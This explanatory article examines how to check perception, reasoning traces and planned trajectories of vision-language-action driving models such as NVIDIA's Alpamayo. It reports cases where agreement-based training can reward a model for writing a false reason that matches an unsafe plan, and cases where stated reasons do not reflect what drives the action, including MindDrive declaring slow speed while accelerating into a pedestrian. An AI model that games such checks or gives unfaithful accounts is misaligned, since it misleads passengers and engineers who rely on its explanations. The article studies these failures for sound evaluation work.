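# Checking perception, reasoning and planned action separately

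## What is being checked, and against what?

Automated driving systems turn camera images and other sensor readings into movement. Some of the newest ones, and some robots, also write a sentence or two at each step giving a reason for the movement. Engineers can compare such a system's internal picture of the scene, its written reason and its planned movement with outside evidence or with one another. Comparing them with one another is easier because it needs no outside evidence, but it tests only whether they are consistent, not whether they are correct.

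### Two ways to build a driving system

The older design is modular. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) traces it to the vehicles of the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American government competition for driverless cars. Perception software finds the road, the vehicles and the people in the sensor data. Prediction software estimates where they will go next, planning software chooses a path, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Each module passes its result to the next in a form an engineer can inspect, such as a list of objects with their positions. Teams could therefore build and test each module separately. The weakness, according to the survey, is that an early mistake carries through the later modules with nothing to correct it.

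A vision-language-action (VLA) model does most of this work inside one neural network. It takes camera images and other inputs and produces text and a planned movement. The movement is usually a planned trajectory, or plan, which is the series of future positions the vehicle is to follow, usually over about six seconds. The text is the reasoning trace, which describes the scene and the decision. Many papers call it a chain of thought. For Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of open driving models, it is usually called a chain of causation, because it is meant to tie a driving decision to a cause in the scene.

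The example here is Alpamayo 1.5, which *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested because it is open and widely used. Several other groups have studied the same family. The model has about 10 billion parameters. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), lists 8.2 billion in a backbone that processes images and text and 2.3 billion in an "action expert" that generates the trajectory. By default, the model takes four recent frames from each of four cameras, a short history of the car's own motion and any route instruction in words. Each query returns one trace and 64 positions a tenth of a second apart, covering 6.4 seconds of driving.

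In August 2026 NVIDIA followed it with Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model that can also answer questions about the scene and draw boxes around the objects in its answers. It can also output meta-actions, which are short manoeuvre labels from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "change lane left". NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page describes the Alpamayo models as cloud-side teachers. Developers can distil smaller models from them to run in a car, and those smaller models would need their own tests.

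How the trace and the plan relate inside such a model matters for everything that follows. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the probability of a trace and a plan, given an observation, as a product:

P(trace, plan | observation) = P(trace | observation) × P(plan | trace, observation)

In the last factor, the plan depends on both the trace and the images. The model can therefore produce a good plan without using the trace, or a bad plan alongside a good trace. The formula also has no term for an object list like the one in a modular system, so a tester who wants to examine Alpamayo 1.5's perception has to elicit it, for instance by asking the model questions about the scene.

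### Three checks of correctness

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h, and a pedestrian has just stepped on to a marked crossing that begins 22 metres ahead. The system's perception output includes a pedestrian on the crossing. Its reasoning trace reads "Stop for the pedestrian on the crossing", and its plan stops the car two metres before the crossing. All three outputs are right, but to establish that, an engineer needs something to check them against.

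Each output is correct if it matches an independent reference, which is evidence about the scene or about safe behaviour that does not come from that output.

For perception, the reference is the pedestrian's actual position. A simulator supplies this exactly because it put the pedestrian there. On a real street, people have to mark the pedestrian in the images, or a second sensor such as a laser scanner has to locate them. ISO (2022), the international standards body, states in its standard on the subject that only a simulation can contain the complete ground truth, and that what a vehicle or a human driver perceives is an incomplete and possibly wrong projection of it. On the road, the reference for perception is therefore another measurement, ideally a more accurate one.

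Checking the reasoning trace requires a reference for the same scene and someone who can compare the text with it. The main concern is grounding, which means whether the trace's claims are true of the scene. Yu and colleagues count a trace as reliable only if its claims about the scene are accurate and visibly supported, the manoeuvre it proposes is safe, and the claims plausibly justify the manoeuvre. In the example, a pedestrian must be visible on the crossing, stopping must be safe, and the pedestrian must be a good reason to stop.

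Two authors judged the traces using the camera frames, the video up to the moment of planning and the car's position. They excluded the planned trajectory so that it could not influence their judgement, which makes the reference independent of the plan. The reference is still human opinion, and a second annotator checked little of it. After the two calibrated together on 20 traces, one labelled the remaining 130 and the other repeated 10 of those, agreeing on 9.

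Checking the plan requires a reference for safe behaviour, which is harder to define than the position of a pedestrian. The reference can come from traffic law, a recording of what a human driver did in the same place, a simulator that registers collisions and departures from the road, or human reviewers who judge whether a trajectory is dangerous.

The usual way to compare a plan with a recording is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of two trajectories. If d₁ is the distance between the planned and recorded positions at the first moment, d₂ at the second, and so on up to T moments, then

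ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

Here are two straight-line plans for the pedestrian example, with distances in metres from the starting point. The human driver in the recording stopped at 20 metres.

| Time | Human driver | Plan A | Error of A | Plan B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 13 | 14 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 s | 19 | 22 | 3 | 16 | 3 |
| 6 s | 20 | 24 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Both plans have an ADE of (1 + 3 + 4) / 3, or about 2.67 metres, but Plan B stops six metres before the crossing and Plan A stops two metres inside it, where the pedestrian is. ADE measures how closely a plan matches what one driver did on one occasion, and it has no term for anything in the car's path. NVIDIA reports a more lenient variant, minADE₆, which keeps only the error of the closest of six sampled trajectories. A low value shows that one of the six was close to the recording, but not which of the six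 a car would have followed.

ADE is used in open-loop testing, where testers score a plan against a fixed recording. In closed-loop testing, the system drives and reacts, in a simulator or on the road. NVIDIA illustrates the difference with a lane change. In an open-loop replay, the car in the next lane follows its recorded path no matter how the system under test moves. In a closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic, that car can brake or swerve, and the system must then respond.

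### Three checks of agreement

Agreement, which many papers call consistency, is a match between two outputs of the same system. Three outputs give three pairs to compare.

- Perception with reasoning: is the pedestrian in the trace also in the system's picture of the scene, and is everything else in the trace there too?
- Reasoning with plan: the trace reads "stop", so do the planned positions come to rest?
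- Perception with plan: does the plan brake for the objects in the picture that are in the way, and does it avoid braking for nothing?

None of these checks needs an outside reference, but they do need a way to compare a sentence with a list of 64 positions, since the two have no common units. Sometimes hand-written rules turn both into meta-actions, and sometimes a language model judges whether they match. Either method can make mistakes. Yu and colleagues note, for example, that in raw coordinates a car following a bend can look like a car changing lanes.

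Comparing the trace with the plan is the most common of the three comparisons, and developers also use it as a training reward. Foutter and colleagues consider it necessary but weak, because the manoeuvre in a trace can be right even when the reasons given for it have little to do with the scene. They split the trace into a scene description, a justification and a meta-action, and test five pairs in the sequence from the images to the trajectory. Only one pair, the images and the scene description, includes something the model did not produce.

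### What the combinations mean

The table shows the pedestrian example under every combination of pass and fail on the three correctness checks. A trace passes if its claims are true and its manoeuvre is a sound response to them. Where two outputs fail together, they are assumed to fail in the same way.

| Perception | Trace | Plan | What happens at the crossing | Fault it suggests | Agreement checks that raise an alarm | Would a trace–plan check alone miss it? |
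|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pedestrian in the picture; "stop for the pedestrian"; car stops | None found | None | Nothing to miss |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pedestrian in the picture; "stop for the pedestrian"; car drives on | Generation of the plan | Trace–plan, perception–plan | No |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Pedestrian in the picture; "stop for the red light", with no light there; car stops | Written reason is false, and the plan probably has another basis | Perception–trace | Yes |
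| Pass | Fail | Fail | Pedestrian in the picture; "crossing clear, keep speed"; car drives on | Reasoning dropped the pedestrian, and the plan matches the faulty trace | Perception–trace, perception–plan | Yes |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | No pedestrian in the picture; "stop for the pedestrian"; car stops | Perception output, or the method of drawing it out | Perception–trace, perception–plan | Yes |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | No pedestrian in the picture; "stop for the pedestrian"; car drives on | Perception, with a plan that ignores the trace | Perception–trace, trace–plan | No |
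| Fail | Fail | Pass | Imaginary red light in the picture, no pedestrian; "stop for the red light"; car stops | Perception and reasoning, with a safe plan by luck | None | Yes |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | No pedestrian in the picture; "crossing clear, keep speed"; car drives on | Probably perception, with the error carried through | None | Yes |

Seven of the eight combinations contain a fault, and a check of trace against plan would pass five of them. Running all three agreement checks catches more of these faults but still misses the worst case, in which the pedestrian is absent from the picture, the trace and the plan. Every pair then agrees, just as it does when the car stops correctly.

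Even when a check raises an alarm, it may not show which output is wrong. Suppose the trace and the plan agree, but both disagree with the perception output. The perception output may have omitted a real pedestrian whom the other two include, so the car stops and no harm follows. Or it may contain a real pedestrian whom the other two omit, so the car drives into the crossing. The agreement checks raise the same alarm in both cases, but accepting the majority view would be right in the first and disastrous in the second. Telling the cases apart requires knowing whether a pedestrian was there.

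In one respect, the table makes agreement checks look better than they are. Plan A above stops two metres inside the crossing, so it would agree perfectly with the trace under a check that reduces the plan to the label "stop".

NVIDIA recommends returning a trace with each trajectory partly because the trace makes it easier to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. A readable trace does help by giving an engineer something to compare with the scene, but the diagnosis depends on making that comparison.

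None of the six checks establishes whether the car stopped because of the pedestrian. Dependence means that changing one thing, such as the trace or an object in view, changes the plan. An engineer can test it by removing the pedestrian from the images and checking whether the plan changes. Faithfulness is a stronger property, which requires the trace to reflect the process that produced the action. Foutter and colleagues distinguish it from what they call functional reasoning, which is reasoning that improves performance. A trace might improve the driving and still misdescribe how the plan came about. They also show that consistent traces do not prove a model is faithful. Under their definition, a faithful model must produce consistent traces, but a model that computes its plan without using the trace can produce them too.

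### The precedent in ISO 21448

Testing the parts before the whole is established practice in road-vehicle safety. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in a system's specification or performance rather than from hardware or software faults. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard has separate clauses on verifying sensing, the planning algorithm and actuation, followed by one on verifying the integrated system. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) likewise read the standard's recommended methods for known hazardous scenarios as addressing individual components as well as the whole system.

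Under ISO (2019), the predecessor of that standard, engineers test sensors for range, precision and timing, and in cold, damp and poor light. They test whether a decision algorithm reacts when required and avoids unwanted action, partly by injecting noise and inputs that trigger hazardous behaviour. Actuators must meet requirements for precision and timing under different loads. Engineers then test the assembled vehicle, because a weakness in one element may cause harm only in combination with a weakness in another.

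The ISO standard's categories of sensing, planning and actuation only partly fit a VLA model. The model's perception corresponds to sensing and its trajectory to planning. Actuation concerns whether the brakes and steering carry out a command, which happens after Alpamayo has produced its output. The 2022 edition has no clause for verifying a written reason. ISO opened a working-draft study for a new edition in July 2026.

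In a modular system, an engineer can test planning separately from perception by giving the planner a correct object list and checking the path it returns. Alpamayo 1.5 has no place to insert such a list, so if its plan runs through the crossing, the engineer has to work out from the images, the trace and the trajectory which stage failed to account for the pedestrian.

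## How does a planned action come to serve as ground truth?

Engineers rarely have an outside record of why a car should have stopped, but they always know where it went or planned to go, so a path often becomes the standard for judging an explanation. Developers compare a model's reasoning trace with the plan the same model has just produced, and they have people or language models write training explanations to fit the recorded path of a human driver. Neither path is ground truth, because the model's plan is one of the outputs under test, and the human path, though it comes from outside the model, may reflect carelessness or a reason that no camera caught. Developers also rely on paths when they score a plan by its distance from a human one or weight perception errors by how the planner reacts to them.

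### Scoring the trace against the model's own plan

The model produces a new trajectory with every reasoning trace. Because the trajectory is a list of numbers, a program can compare the two across millions of examples with little compute and get the same result each time. The comparison also tests whether the trace matches what the car is about to do, which an explanation has to get right. If a passenger reads "Stop for the pedestrian" when the car is about to hold its speed, the passenger is misled about what the car will do, even if the sentence describes the street accurately.

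NVIDIA built this comparison into the training of Alpamayo-R1, an earlier model in the Alpamayo family. The model first learned by imitating human paths and labelled traces. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model's traces and plans could contradict each other after imitation alone. At one stop sign, the trace had the car stop and then accelerate, but in the plan the car stopped halfway and never moved off. The developers therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several trace–plan pairs for the same scene and a program scores each pair. Training then makes the pairs that score above the group's average more likely.

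The program awards the agreement score in four steps:

1. It converts the plan into a sequence of meta-actions. NVIDIA's list has seven for speed, including "gentle decelerate", "maintain speed" and "stop", and seven for direction, including "steer left" and "go straight".
2. It parses the trace for the intended behaviour, using a fixed list of driving decisions such as yielding, following the vehicle ahead or changing lane. One decision can correspond to several meta-actions. A left lane change, for instance, may consist of steering left, steering briefly right to straighten up, and going straight.
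3. Hand-written rules compare the two. The pair scores 1 if they match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they differ in either.
4. If the program cannot find a recognised decision in the trace, the pair also scores 0.

This calculation uses neither the camera images nor the human driver's path, so stopping for an imaginary red light scores as well as stopping for the real pedestrian.

Two other rewards use outside evidence. For the reasoning reward, a large language model trained for reasoning is given the latest camera images, the model's trace and a reference trace from the training data, and scores from 0 to 5 how well the behaviour and causes in the model's trace match the reference. The trajectory reward penalises distance from the human path, collisions and jerk (abrupt change in acceleration).

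NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model. The figures describe the most likely of six outputs for each scene.

| Training | ADE (m) | Reasoning score (0–5) | Agreement (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
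| With reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the traces moved closer to their references, but their agreement with the plans fell from 0.62 to 0.53. NVIDIA interprets this as a sign that the explanations were fluent but did not constrain the action. The same run also shows that whether the traces count as better depends on whether they are compared with the references or with the plans.

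Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 0.85 and lowered ADE, which means the plans moved closer to the human paths. The drop in ADE is more informative, because the agreement reward does not measure distance from a human path. ADE probably fell because the reference traces describe what the human driver did. The reasoning reward pulls the model's trace towards the human's manoeuvre, and the agreement reward then pulls the plan towards the trace. Close encounters with other road users rose slightly at this step, from 5.8% to 6.2%, and fell to 3.7% only when NVIDIA added a safety reward.

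Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, went further and made agreement the only reward. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to plan paths through roadworks. It writes a reason, chooses one of five steering labels, and plots 15 future points in the camera image. To turn those points into a label, a program calculates their average bend:

κ̄ = mean of (vᵢ × vᵢ₊₁) / (|vᵢ| |vᵢ₊₁|)

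Here vᵢ is the step from one planned point to the next, and × is the cross product. Each term is the sine of the angle between two successive steps, so an average of 0.03 corresponds to a bend of about 1.7 degrees per step in the image. An average below 0.03 in either direction counts as "go straight", one from 0.03 up to 0.08 as "steer left" or "steer right", and anything larger as a sharp steer. The model scores 1 if this label matches the one it declared, 0.5 if the direction is right but the sharpness is wrong, and 0 otherwise, including when the output is in the wrong format.

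On 2,032 validation samples from 110 clips, agreement rose from 80.2% to 100%. ADE over all 15 points fell from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels, and the share of plans that ran into an obstacle fell from 11.49% to 7.03%. ADE over the first five points rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.74 pixels. Jiang and colleagues conclude that agreement alone is a sufficient reward. Their results do show that this reward can help a model that has already learned from human paths, at least in open-loop testing. They are weaker evidence about the explanations, because the reward compares the steering label with the path and does not use the written reason.

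Perfect agreement also doesn't show what the model changed to reach it. In most mismatches before this training, the model declared a steer but the path was straight. The model could fix such a case by bending the path or by declaring "go straight".

### Two ways to remove a mismatch

Suppose the trace in the pedestrian example reads "Stop for the pedestrian on the crossing", but the plan continues straight at 8 metres per second and enters the crossing, 22 metres ahead, after 2.75 seconds.

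Under Alpamayo-R1's rules, the trace implies slowing or stopping and the plan becomes "maintain speed, go straight". The pair scores 0 because the speeds differ. If the plan is the standard, the trace is the faulty output because it describes a stop that the car will not make. Judged against the scene, however, the trace is right and the plan endangers the pedestrian.

The score of 0 does not distinguish between these readings, which matters when the score is used to train the model. Suppose the model produces four pairs for this scene and agreement is the only reward. The group's average reward is then 0.5.

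| Trace | Plan | Agreement reward | Reward minus average | Judged by the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop for the pedestrian" | Stops before the crossing | 1 | +0.5 | Both right |
| "Crossing clear, keep speed" | Drives on | 1 | +0.5 | Both wrong |
| "Stop for the pedestrian" | Drives on | 0 | −0.5 | Trace right, plan wrong |
| "Stop for the pedestrian" | Drives on | 0 | −0.5 | Trace right, plan wrong |

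Training encourages the top two pairs equally because the text and the plan agree perfectly in both. The model can remove the mismatch by learning to stop, which corrects the plan, or by learning to write that the crossing is clear, which replaces a true sentence with a false one.

Alpamayo-R1's other rewards should favour stopping. If the reference trace mentions the pedestrian, "Crossing clear, keep speed" gets a low reasoning score, and a plan that hits the pedestrian gets the collision penalty. WorkDrive has no such rewards, and its steering label is "go straight" whether the car stops or drives on in a straight line. All four pairs would therefore earn 1 if the model declared that label each time.

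Data can help settle whether the plan deserves more trust than the words. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (*Commit2Drive*, 2026) examined MindDrive, a driving model that states a decision about speed alongside its trajectory. They compared both with what the expert driver did in recordings from a driving simulator. The decision and the trajectory conflicted in 66.4% of the frames. In those conflicts, the stated decision was wrong 71% of the time and the trajectory 13%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training that mainly rewards the trajectory and neglects the words.

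For that model, siding with the trajectory would usually be right, but it would be wrong in about one conflict in eight. One of the paper's closed-loop simulator runs shows how serious such an error can be. MindDrive repeatedly stated that it would keep to a slow or moderate speed while its planned trajectory accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian. Changing the stated decision to "accelerate" would have made the two outputs agree but would not have prevented the collision.

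Yu and colleagues do the reverse and use the trace as a specification for the plan. They do this only after the trace passes a check against the scene, because a plan can agree with an unsafe trace, and a plan that departs from a bad trace may be good. In the pedestrian example, the trace would pass this check, so the mismatch would count against the plan.

### Explanations written with hindsight

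A model that learns by imitation needs example reasoning traces. A recording of a drive contains the images and the path but no reasons, so a person or language model has to add them afterwards, usually knowing what the driver did.

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early dataset of this kind, BDD-X. It contains 6,984 dashboard-camera videos, about 77 hours of driving, with more than 26,000 annotated actions. The researchers hired online workers who knew American driving rules and asked them to imagine being driving instructors. For each action, a worker entered what the car did in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). Workers could pause the video and move back and forth through it, so they could watch the car stop and then go back to look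 for a reason.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are observers' post-hoc rationalisations, not the drivers' own. They defend them by arguing that visible evidence usually indicates why people drive as they do, and they measured how far two workers agreed. In 165 intervals, two workers described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 200.72 on CIDEr, a measure of shared wording. When the researchers replaced one reason with one from a different video with the same action description, the score was 136.72. The workers were clearly responding to the particular scene, but a reason from another scene still scored about two-thirds as high because it explained the same action.

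The study also distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour after the fact. The driving network used attention, a set of weights over regions of the image, and predicted acceleration and change of course. Kim and colleagues built three versions of a text generator that received these predictions. The first reused the driving network's attention weights. The second had its own weights but was penalised during training when they diverged from the driving network's. The third, the rationalising version, had its own weights and no penalty.

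In one scene, the driving network attended to the vehicle in front. The introspective versions produced explanations that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalising version, which had missed that vehicle, produced "because it's turning to the right". But human judges rated the versions about equally overall. On 250 video intervals, at least two of three judges rated the explanation correct in 66.0% of cases for the version with the penalty, 64.0% for the rationalising version and 62.4% for the one that reused the weights. The top two differed by five intervals. Judges who see only the video and the sentence can tell whether a reason is plausible, but not what influenced the network. Attention is also only partial evidence of what influenced it, because, as Kim and colleagues note, a region with a high weight may have no causal effect on the driving.

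NVIDIA's chain-of-causation data for Alpamayo-R1, which covers 700,000 video segments, includes safeguards against some of these problems. Its developers criticise earlier datasets for showing labellers the entire video, which allowed a trace to cite events that had not yet happened. For example, a trace could wrongly attribute the car's braking to a child who runs into the road four seconds later.

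The human labelling procedure begins with a keyframe, typically half a second before the car changes its behaviour. Annotators examine the two seconds before the keyframe and list whatever might influence the decision, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. They then examine the six seconds after it and discard the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, they identify the driver's first decision and write a trace that uses only causes from their list, along with any relevant route instruction or traffic signal. The labelling tool separates past from future footage. A different annotator checks each label, and experienced auditors also review 10% to 20% of them.

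Only about a tenth of the data has human-verified labels. For the rest, a program picks keyframes when the car's meta-action changes, and a model such as GPT-5 writes the trace. The model receives the video along with the car's path, motion data and meta-actions. It is prompted to find possible causes in the two seconds of history and to use the next six seconds to determine the decision. It then ranks the causes and keeps those that directly influenced the decision.

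These rules can keep future events out of the trace, but the writer still knows what the car did next when choosing among present causes. A busy street usually has several reasons to brake and several to keep going. For the automatic labels, keeping the past separate from the future also depends on GPT-5 following its prompt. The keyframe is also a clue, since its position depends on when the driver acted.

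*Alpamayo-R1* reports evidence that the structure helps. NVIDIA evaluated the labels by asking GPT-5 true-or-false questions about decisions, causes and the links between them in 2,000 samples. The structured traces scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form ones, and GPT-5's verdicts matched human ones 92% of the time. This supports the claim that the structured traces give clearer and more relevant causes, but it cannot establish that those causes led the driver to act, because nobody asked the driver.

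WorkDrive, which adapted NVIDIA's procedure for roadworks, shows how easily information about the future can get back into the labels. When the labelling model picks causes, it receives the current frame and two earlier ones but no later images, so that it cannot work backwards from the outcome. It also receives a list that separates objects "on the path" from peripheral ones. The program that makes this list draws a corridor around the driver's future path. A barrier that the driver steered well clear of may fall outside the corridor and be listed as peripheral, although it was the reason for steering. The trained model never receives this list while driving, but the explanations it learns to imitate depend on it.

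Some developers avoid the problem of invented causes by labelling only the decision. *DriveMA* (2026) presents meta-actions calculated from expert trajectories as an alternative to expensive human annotation and to a teacher model's reasoning, which is difficult to verify. Most of the labelling follows fixed rules, although *DriveMA* acknowledges that the path alone cannot reliably distinguish some steering manoeuvres. Zhang and colleagues likewise derive a speed decision from the expert's next three seconds of driving. If the car ends below 0.5 metres per second, for example, the label is "stop". Because the label is derived from the trajectory, the two agree "by construction", as Zhang and colleagues put it, and the label can never record that the driver chose badly.

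Suppose the human driver in the recording had not noticed the pedestrian, had driven over the crossing at 8 metres per second and had narrowly missed them. NVIDIA's human annotators should discard this clip as unsafe. If they miss it, whoever writes the reference trace has to explain why the car kept going, and "Crossing clear, keep speed" fits what the driver did. A model that reproduces both the sentence and the path then gets full marks for agreement, probably a high reasoning score, and no penalty for distance from the human path. It also avoids the collision penalty, because the driver it copied did not hit anyone.

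## How can a plan and its explanation agree while both are wrong?

A reasoning trace and a plan can agree and both be wrong if they start from the same mistaken picture of the scene. A model that has missed a pedestrian on a crossing is likely to write "Crossing clear, keep speed" and plan to drive on. The trace and plan would match just as well if the crossing were empty, so their agreement is no evidence of whether anyone is on it. In a model like Alpamayo 1.5, which has no object list, the picture is whatever information from the images feeds both the trace and the plan.

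### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a model's picture of the scene is wrong in 100 of 1,000 test scenes, and its trace and plan agree 95% of the time whether the picture is right or wrong. They agree in 95 of the 100 scenes the model gets wrong and 855 of the 900 it gets right. Of the 950 scenes that pass the agreement check, 95 still contain a mistake, which is 10%, the same rate as before the check.

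A mistake in perception might also make the trace and the plan disagree more often. If agreement falls to 60% when the picture is wrong, 60 of the wrong scenes pass the check, along with the same 855 right ones. The chance of a mistake after agreement is then 60 in 915, or about 6.6%, so agreement gives an engineer little reassurance. A mismatch is more informative. Of the 85 scenes that fail the check, 40 (47%) contain a mistake, which is good reason to investigate them.

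The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds:

odds of a mistake after agreement = odds before × P(agree | picture wrong) / P(agree | picture right)

The fraction is called a likelihood ratio. The odds before the check are 100 to 900, or 0.111. Multiplying them by a ratio of 0.60 / 0.95 gives odds of 0.070, which correspond to the 6.6% probability above. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In the table, agreement stays at 95% for right pictures and varies for wrong ones.

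| Agreement when the picture is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a mistake after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| 95% | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 6.6% |
| 9% | 0.09 | 1.0% |

Agreement would cut the risk of a mistake from 10% to 1% only if the trace and the plan contradicted each other in about nine of every ten scenes that the model gets wrong. The top row is also possible. A model that misses a pedestrian treats a scene that calls for a precise stop as an empty road, and a matching sentence and path may be easier to produce for an empty road. A mistake would then be slightly more likely when the trace and the plan agree.

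Training for agreement can push the ratio towards 1. Jiang and colleagues trained their roadworks model until its steering label and its path agreed in every validation sample. If every output passes, both probabilities in the ratio equal 1, so a match on those samples cannot distinguish a right picture from a wrong one. When agreement is below 100%, the ratio cannot be calculated from the overall agreement rate alone. An engineer also has to sort the scenes by whether the model's picture of them was right, which requires an independent reference.

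Agreement between a plan and its explanation seems reassuring, perhaps because agreement between independent observers is much stronger evidence. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing and two systems each miss pedestrians 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both detect the pedestrian 81% of the time and both miss 1% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that both have missed is 1 in 82, or 1.2%. If half of each system's misses come from a shared cause, such as glare on the same camera, that chance rises to 5.8%. If all of them do, it is 10%, the same as for one system alone.

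In a VLA model, the trace and the plan use the same images and much of the same network. Comparing them can expose a fault that arises after perception, such as a plan that ignores a correct trace. But the comparison is poor at detecting errors in perception itself, and Yu and colleagues found unsafe plans that agreed with their traces.

### A chain from the images to the path

Foutter and colleagues set out formally what it would take for a trace to reflect how a plan came about. In their strictest version of a faithful model, each step depends only on the step before it:

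P(trace, plan | observation) = P(scene description | observation) × P(justification | scene description) × P(meta-action | justification) × P(plan | meta-action)

In the pedestrian example, the images lead to the description "A pedestrian is on the marked crossing ahead". The description leads to the justification that the car must give way, which leads to the meta-action "stop", which leads to a path on which the car stops. The images can affect the path only through the words.

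This can be tested by overwriting one step and checking that all the later steps follow from the new version. In an example from the paper, changing the meta-action from lane keeping to a right turn has to produce a path that turns right, even though the images still favour staying in lane. Foutter and colleagues call a model that behaves this way mechanistically faithful. Such a model can still be unsafe. If someone overwrote "stop" with "keep speed", it would drive the car into the crossing with the pedestrian in full view.

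Interventions of this kind are generally impractical as a training target, according to Foutter and colleagues, so they check finished outputs for consistency instead. They test five links:

- Images to scene description: is the description true of the camera image?
- Scene description to justification: does the justification follow from the description?
- Justification to meta-action: does the chosen manoeuvre follow from the justification?
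- Meta-action to trajectory: does the path carry out that manoeuvre?
- Justification to trajectory: does the path do what the justification describes, regardless of the label in between?

Each link scores 1 or 0, and the scores are multiplied, so one failure gives the whole trace a score of 0. Foutter and colleagues offer a proof that if a model is mechanistically faithful and the judge never errs, every trace the model produces will pass all five links. Each step comes only from its predecessor, so they take it to be consistent with that predecessor. The justification can affect the path only through the meta-action, so they take the fifth link to hold as well.

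This proof relies on the assumption that a step produced from the previous one also matches it in meaning. A model might overlook the pedestrian, write "The crossing is empty" and drive on because of that sentence. Changing the sentence would change the plan, so the trace reflects how the model produced the action. But the trace fails the first link because the crossing is not empty. So a faithful model is certain to pass all five links only if it also describes the scene correctly and reasons without mistakes.

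A model can also write a trace that passes every check without using it to decide what to do. For example, a car might stop because the vehicle in front has braked, while its trace gives a pedestrian as the reason. All five links hold, because the pedestrian is there, giving way is a sound reason to stop, and the car stops. But the car would have stopped even if the pedestrian were absent.

Of the five links, only the one between the images and the description can reveal a mistake that the rest of the trace and the plan share. Even there, the judge would have to count omissions as errors, because "A two-lane road with a marked crossing ahead" is true of the scene but leaves out the pedestrian.

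### Where one planner's chain broke

Foutter and colleagues applied the five links to their own planner, which had been trained by imitation but not yet by reinforcement learning. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge each link from the camera view, a bird's-eye plot of the path and a chart of the car's speed. The planner was trained on data from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany and 15,000 others from the United States. They later turned the links into a training reward.

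| Link | Consistent, Germany | Consistent, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Images to scene description | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| Scene description to justification | 68.5% | 71.1% |
| Justification to meta-action | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Meta-action to trajectory | 60.1% | 64.2% |
| Justification to trajectory | 43.2% | 46.6% |
| All five links | 27.7% | 31.8% |

The planner nearly always chose a manoeuvre that followed from its justification, but more than half of its descriptions of German scenes did not match the image. The unfamiliar country explains little of this, since its descriptions of American scenes scored only slightly better.

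In the German outputs, a match between justification and meta-action was almost no evidence that the description was grounded in the images. Only 4.9% of the outputs failed the link between justification and meta-action, while 52.0% failed the link between images and description. At least 47.1% must therefore have combined an ungrounded description with a meta-action that followed from its justification. If an engineer kept only the outputs whose justification and meta-action matched, 49.5% to 54.7% of them would still have ungrounded descriptions, compared with 52.0% before the selection.

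Checking whether the meta-action matches the path might be more informative. Among outputs that passed this check, the published rates show only that the share with ungrounded descriptions could be anywhere from 20% to 54%. This range does not measure dangerous errors, because an ungrounded description may be wrong about a lane marking rather than a pedestrian.

If the five links failed independently, the share of outputs passing all five would be the product of their German pass rates. That product, calculated from the published figures, is about 8%, far below the measured 27.7%, so failures tend to occur in the same outputs. Some of this clustering is expected because two of the links involve the same trajectory. But that overlap doesn't explain all of it, since leaving out the link between justification and trajectory raises the product only to about 19%. Some scenes are probably harder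 at every step, and Gemini's verdict on one link may also have influenced its verdict on another.

Foutter and colleagues also checked the judge, Gemini, by having four people label 100 traces and comparing its verdicts with the majority view wherever there was one. Gemini matched the majority in 78 of 90 cases for scene grounding and in 90 of 95 for the link between justification and meta-action. The people agreed with each other least about grounding. Their average Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.475 for grounding and 0.685 for the link between justification and meta-action. The 48.0% is therefore one of the less certain figures in the table.

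Gemini also wrote the traces the planner learned from. If Gemini regularly misreads some feature of a street, the planner may have learned the same misreading, and Gemini may then approve it.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Researchers who study language models have long distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged evaluators to keep the two criteria separate. The human judges in Kim and colleagues' driving study could rate only plausibility.

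An explanation can be plausible and state the real basis of a plan, and still be wrong. If a pedestrian is on the crossing, "Crossing clear, keep speed" is wrong, but it can seem plausible to someone who has not seen the pedestrian, and it can be the real basis of the plan.

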